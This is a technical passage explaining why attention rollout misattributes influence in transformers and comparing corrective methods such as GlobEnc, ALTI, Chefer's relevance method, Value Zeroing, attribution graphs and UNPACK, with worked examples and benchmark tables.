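Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood and other health measurements, each treated as a token. They computed κ for the average rollout matrix on a test set. In the table, R² is the share of variation in age that the model accounts for.

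| Layers | κ of the rollout | 0.5ᴸ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.69 |

At 20 layers, rollout gives practically the same scores whichever position one reads. This collapse does not visibly harm the model, which predicts age as well as the three-layer version.

The third column suggests that the speed of the collapse in these models mostly reflects the assumed λ. If every position had the same attention row at each layer, rollout rows would differ only through the path that never leaves its position, and κ would be exactly 0.5ᴸ. The measured values stay within about 1.6 times this figure at every depth in the table. With λ = 0.1 and identical attention rows, κ would still be 0.12 after 20 layers.

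Rola's analysis supports this for larger models. Biccari and colleagues had proved that one mixed layer with attention matrix A has a coefficient of at most ½(1 + κ(A)). Rola generalises this bound to (1 − λ) + λκ(A). He finds that it is exact if, for some pair of positions with the most dissimilar attention rows, each position attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. This condition held among image patches or words at every layer for essentially every input to DINOv2, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

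For such a layer with κ(A) = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.75 if λ is 0.5 and 0.95 if λ is 0.1. Over 24 layers, the products of these coefficients are 0.001 and 0.29. The products are only upper limits, because the coefficient of a whole rollout can be much smaller than the product of its layers' coefficients. A small product therefore proves that the rows have become alike, but they may also be alike when the product is large.

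### What a collapsed rollout can still tell

The common row can still be informative. In Biccari and colleagues' models, 50–78% of its six highest-ranked variables were also in the top six of a gradient-based approximation to SHAP, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Over all 72 variables, however, the two rankings were nearly uncorrelated at every depth. Differences between training runs do not explain the lack of correlation, since rollout rankings from separate runs correlated at about 0.65–0.80.

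The common row was also nearly flat. Moving about 7.5% of the total score would make it perfectly even, so most variables had very similar scores and their order depended on small differences. Rollout may identify a few tokens that the whole network draws on but give little information about the rest. This could also be why it worked reasonably well on the wafer images, where many patches may have drawn on the same defect.

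Once the lower layers have collapsed, the attention weights in the layers above make almost no difference to the rollout scores, so the scores can hardly show which position read what. This happens because each new layer replaces the rows below it with weighted averages of those rows, and averaging identical rows changes nothing. If κ for the lower layers is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, any change to attention in the layers above can alter a position's scores by at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ in total. Whether the readout position gave a token a weight of 0 or 0.9 at the last layer, the token's rollout score would be the same to five decimal places.

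## What tracing by attention weights alone leaves out

Correcting the residual weight still leaves much of rollout's error, so the remaining error probably comes from rollout's other assumptions. Most proposed fixes replace each layer's attention matrix with a better measurement, then multiply the matrices across layers as rollout does.

### Large weights on short vectors

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector that the value and output matrices produce, so a token's contribution also depends on the length of that vector. Suppose a head gives a full stop a weight of 0.9 and "key" a weight of 0.1, and their vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The full stop then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "key" one of length 0.5. Rollout would assign the full stop nine times as much influence as "key", although the full stop's contribution is less than a fifth as long.

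Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the vector that position i receives from position j:

‖Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ)‖

Here fʰ(xⱼ) is the vector at position j after head h's value and output matrices transform it. The formula sums over heads before taking the length, so opposite vectors from two heads cancel, as they do in the model.

Modarressi and colleagues tested how much this helps in their BERT models. Using lengths instead of attention weights, with the residual connection left out in both cases, raised rollout's correlation with gradient scores from 0.12 or less to 0.44 on SST-2, 0.47 on MNLI and 0.43 on HateXplain. The two versions differ only in whether they include the values, so the gain comes from including them.

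### Erased and opposing contributions

A value matrix can also remove one part of a vector and leave the rest. In the earlier example, M attends to K at layer 1 and R attends to M at layer 2. Suppose the layer 2 value and output matrices erase the direction of k but leave m and r unchanged. The final vector at R is then 1.63m + 1.65r, with nothing from K. The attention weights are the same, so rollout still gives K a score of 0.18.

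Measuring vector lengths does not fix this. Suppose that at layer 1, K supplies a vector of length 0.8 to position M, whose own vector has length 1.2, so K's share is 40%. At layer 2, M supplies a vector of length 1.08 to R, whose own vector has length 1.74, so M's share is 38%. Multiplying the two shares gives K a score of 0.15 for its influence on R. Each share is correct for its own layer, but the 40% describes M's combined vector after layer 1. R received only the part that M already had, and none of what K supplied.

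The matrices can also reverse a contribution. If layer 2 turned k into −k, K would contribute −0.72k to the final vector. If adding k makes a plural verb more likely, K would make it less likely, yet its rollout score would still be 0.18. If a second path carried +0.72k, the two contributions would cancel, but rollout would add the paths' scores.

Ferrando and colleagues take direction into account in a method called ALTI. Let yᵢ be the output of a layer's attention part at position i, and Tᵢ(xⱼ) the part of it that comes from position j. Instead of the length of Tᵢ(xⱼ), they measure how close it is to the whole output:

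cᵢⱼ ∝ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁)

The subscript 1 means the length is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method scales the scores in each row to add up to 1, then multiplies the matrices across layers.

Suppose two positions contribute 5 and −2 to a one-dimensional output of 3. Measuring the contributions by length would give them shares of 71% and 29%. Under ALTI, the first contribution is 2 away from the output and scores 1 before scaling. The second is 5 away, more than the output's own length, so it scores zero. This avoids counting the second position as support for the output, but the zero doesn't show that the position opposed it, even though removing that contribution would raise the output from 3 to 5.

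ALTI also gives K a score of 0.13 in the example where layer 2 erases k, because it still multiplies shares. In practice it did much better than rollout. Ferrando and colleagues removed up to half of the tokens from BERT's input, highest-scoring first, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
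| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

GlobEnc is Modarressi and colleagues' full method, which uses vector lengths. Most of ALTI's advantage over lengths came from comparing each vector with the output, which alone raised the score on SST-2 from 0.134 to 0.300. Replacing ordinary distance with the sum of absolute values then raised it to 0.317. ALTI leaves out the classifier applied to the final vector, so, like rollout, it gives the same scores for every class.

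### One head among many

Suppose a layer has 12 heads. The first gives token K a weight of 0.9 and the other 11 each give it 0.01, while all 12 give token J a weight of 0.1. Rollout averages the heads, which gives 0.084 for K and 0.1 for J, so it ranks J higher in this layer even if the first head alone determines the answer.

Kamath and colleagues found a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where averaging attention over heads would hide what determines the answer. The model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. An average over all heads could therefore show attention to "banana" in both cases. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in these heads' queries, attention shifted from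 the first group to the second, and the answer changed to no. In other tests, scaling the output of a single head was enough to change the answer.

A method from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, weights each head's attention before averaging. It starts from the score of one class and passes credit, called relevance, backward through the network. It also computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight. With R for the relevance of the attention weights and ∇A for their gradients, each layer's matrix is

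Ā = I + meanₕ (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means that negative products are set to zero. Rollout uses I + meanₕ A instead, apart from the rescaling. With the formula above, a head with no effect on the class score adds nothing, and a picture of a dog and a cat can produce a different map for each animal.

If layer 2 erases k and its attention stays fixed, this method correctly gives K a score of zero. Raising M's weight on K at layer 1 would only add more of k to M, which layer 2 erases, so the class score would not change and the gradient for that weight is zero. Unlike lengths and ALTI's distances, this method's measurement at layer 1 takes the later layers into account.

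Chefer and colleagues tested a vision transformer on ImageNet by masking pixels and measuring accuracy as more of them disappeared. They also compared each map with the outline of the labelled object:

| Method | Most relevant pixels first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
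| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Chefer's method, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| Chefer's method, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

The last layer alone beats rollout on two of the three measures, so most of the improvement comes from the gradients and relevance, and less from multiplying the layers. Multiplying mattered much more in BERT, where it raised GlobEnc's correlation with gradient scores on SST-2 from 0.41 for the last layer alone to 0.77. The models and the tests both differ, so it's hard to say which accounts for this.

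### Normalisation and MLPs

Layer normalisation multiplies each dimension of a vector by a learned factor, which can greatly change how much each source appears to contribute. Suppose a position's own contribution is (1, 1) and the context contributes (0.1, 1). By length, the context's share is 42%. If the first normalisation in the layer multiplies the first dimension by 10, the contributions become (10, 1) and (1, 1), and the context's share falls to 12%. If the second normalisation multiplies the same dimension by 0.1, the share returns to 42%. This example ignores the subtraction of the mean and the MLP between the two normalisations. Measuring between the two steps would, in this case, understate the context's share of the layer's output.

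Something like this appears to happen in BERT. Modarressi and colleagues added the parts of the layer one at a time and correlated the resulting scores with gradient scores:

| Rollout of vector lengths, including | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Residual connection and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Residual connection and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

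They found that a few dimensions have extreme factors in both normalisations, and that the two sets of factors tend to go in opposite directions. They suspect the effects partly cancel, which would explain why a more complete account of the attention part gave worse scores until it included the rest of the layer.

However, the size of this effect depends on the test. In Ferrando and colleagues' removal test on SST-2, vector lengths scored 0.134 with only the first normalisation, and GlobEnc, which includes both, scored 0.174. This gain is modest compared with the jump from −0.21 to 0.77. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference.

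None of these measurements covers the MLP. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs max(0, k + m − 1), where k is 1 if the position holds information from token K and 0 otherwise, and m is defined the same way for token M. The neuron outputs 1 if both are present and 0 if either is missing. An equal split would credit each token with half the output, but removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0.

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) account for the MLP with a method called Value Zeroing. It sets one token's value vectors to zero in every head of a layer and leaves the queries and keys unchanged. It then recomputes the layer's output, running both normalisations and the MLP, and measures the cosine distance from the original output. They zero the values instead of removing the token's whole vector because removal would also change the attention weights.

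They tested the method on BERT with sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of a hidden word. After multiplying each method's matrices across layers, they correlated the scores with blank-out:

| Method | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

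Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, but 0.31 is still weak. GlobEnc's correlation was 0.77 with gradient scores but near zero with ablation, so a high correlation with gradients doesn't guarantee agreement with ablation. The two tests also used different tasks and readout positions.

Mohebbi and colleagues also report that Value Zeroing tracks how well a probe can distinguish singular from plural at each layer, with a correlation across layers of about 0.65, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for plain vector lengths. BERT has only 12 layers, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

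Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection intact, so it doesn't measure how much of its own vector a position keeps, information that tracing through several layers also requires. It would give K a positive score in the example where layer 2 erases k, because zeroing K's value changes M at layer 1 and zeroing M's value changes R at layer 2. It is also slow because, as Huang and Chan note, it requires many forward passes.

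### What each repair still assumes

All four methods multiply matrices across layers, but they drop different assumptions:

| Method | Now takes into account | Still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | Value vectors, the actual residual connection, both normalisations | MLPs, negative contributions, changes in attention |
| ALTI | Value vectors and their direction, the actual residual connection, the first normalisation | MLPs, the second normalisation, negative contributions, changes in attention |
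| Chefer's method | The effect of each head on a chosen class, through all later layers | Negative contributions, changes in attention too large for a gradient to capture |
| Value Zeroing | Value vectors, both normalisations, MLPs | Negative contributions, changes in attention, how much the residual connection keeps |

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that studies should report them along with the scores. Newer methods combine some of these corrections with other measurements. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), HETA uses attention and value vectors together with second derivatives and the effect of masking tokens. FlashTrace traces attribution through the intermediate tokens that a language model generates before its answer.

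### Different weights, same output

A separate objection, from Brunner and colleagues, is that a head's output may not determine its attention weights. Suppose a head's value vectors at three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2. The middle token gets all the attention in the first case and none in the second, but everything the model computes from the head's output is the same.

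The general argument is a dimension count. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors at n positions, so that the head's output is AT, where A holds the attention weights. If the head has d dimensions, T has at most d independent rows. When n is larger than d, some combination of the rows with nonzero coefficients therefore adds up to zero, and adding those coefficients to the attention weights leaves AT unchanged. The new weights must still add up to 1, which removes one dimension from the possible changes. They must also stay non-negative, but this only limits the size of the change, since softmax weights are all positive. A head with 64 dimensions therefore always has other attention weights that give the same output once the input has at least 66 tokens.

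Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call what remains effective attention. In BERT, it matches the ordinary weights for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and diverges from them as inputs get longer. BERT's middle layers give large weights to SEP, a separator token, but this peak disappears in effective attention. That fits the earlier finding about short value vectors, because a token whose value vector is zero always has zero effective attention.

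Effective attention is hard to interpret as a record of what a head read, though. In the three-token example, it is (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) for both sets of weights. The middle token gets 0.29 even when its actual weight is zero, and the numbers don't add up to 1. Effective attention can also be negative. The argument shows that a head's weights can't be recovered from its output, but the model computed that output from one particular set of weights, which an observer can inspect directly.

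### Explaining where heads attend

Attribution graphs measure influence without multiplying shares. Their nodes are interpretable features inside the model, and their edges measure how much one feature contributes to another on a given prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a common way to build them. The researcher replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using features, adds a correction for any error, and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The result is a linear model that matches the original on that one input. Contributions in this model can be positive or negative and pass through the actual value and output matrices, so K would correctly get zero if layer 2 erased k.

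However, a graph built with frozen attention patterns shows where information flows but not why the model attends where it does. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for the image generator FLUX.1, acknowledges this limitation.

Kamath and colleagues extend the graphs in two ways. They break attention scores down into pairs of features, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, and they record how much each head contributes to each edge. For a source feature with strength aₛ and direction vₛ, and a target feature with strength aₜ and direction vₜ, head h contributes

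aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) × (attention weight from the target's position to the source's)

Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices. The number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so the researchers place features at every layer and let each edge cross only one layer. With this approach, contributions through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

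The extended graphs still have gaps. When Haiku chose 1945 from three options for the year World War II ended, the graph showed heads attending to an option marked by a "correct answer" feature. The researchers could not fully trace how the model had recognised the answer as correct, because some of the information from other tokens was in the error terms. In the "Aunt Sally" case, when they froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts to, which a trace of the original run cannot show.

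Other recent work also looks for the causes of attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into interpretable parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) draws edges to a head's output from both keys and values at earlier positions. These edges are gradients, so they miss keys with almost no attention weight, for the reason given earlier.

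*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse. In one example about opposites, five late-layer key–query pairs accounted for 80% of the attribution from features for "large" to the output "small". The researchers could then measure which other features influenced those keys and queries. The same analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated circuit, so the simpler circuit was partly a result of the extra training.

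In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace signed credit through values, keys, queries and MLPs using a single forward pass. Their method, UNPACK, starts from the predicted token's score. At each head, it divides the credit among positions according to how far each one's value pushed the output in the relevant direction. It then splits each position's credit equally among the value, key and query, and passes each share back to the components that wrote them. The equal split is a convention, but they report that their results are stable under other choices.

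One test of UNPACK used the "Mary" and "John" circuit in GPT-2 small, where S-Inhibition heads change the Name Movers' queries. Across 100 prompts, UNPACK always found S-Inhibition heads on the query route, with a median rank of first among earlier heads. On the key route, they appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of tenth. This is good evidence that UNPACK can tell the two routes apart, at least in a circuit that researchers already knew.

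UNPACK does not fully solve the problem of erased contributions. Below the top of the network, it divides a head's credit according to the head's own output, even if the next layer doesn't use all of that output. In the K, M, R example, layer 1's attention output at M is 0.8k + 0.2m, so K would get about 94% of any credit that reached this head through the values, even if layer 2 erased k. UNPACK also holds the attention weights at their original values and gives no credit to a position with zero weight, so it cannot show that a different token at that position would have attracted attention.

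Chen and colleagues also found that components in the lowest layer got high credit on every prompt, whether or not it involved the task. When they switched to matched prompts without the task, the known circuit's components in layers 2–6 appeared in the traces 30–70 percentage points less often, while the lowest layer barely changed. They needed this second set of prompts to distinguish components that mattered for the task from ones that contribute to almost any output.
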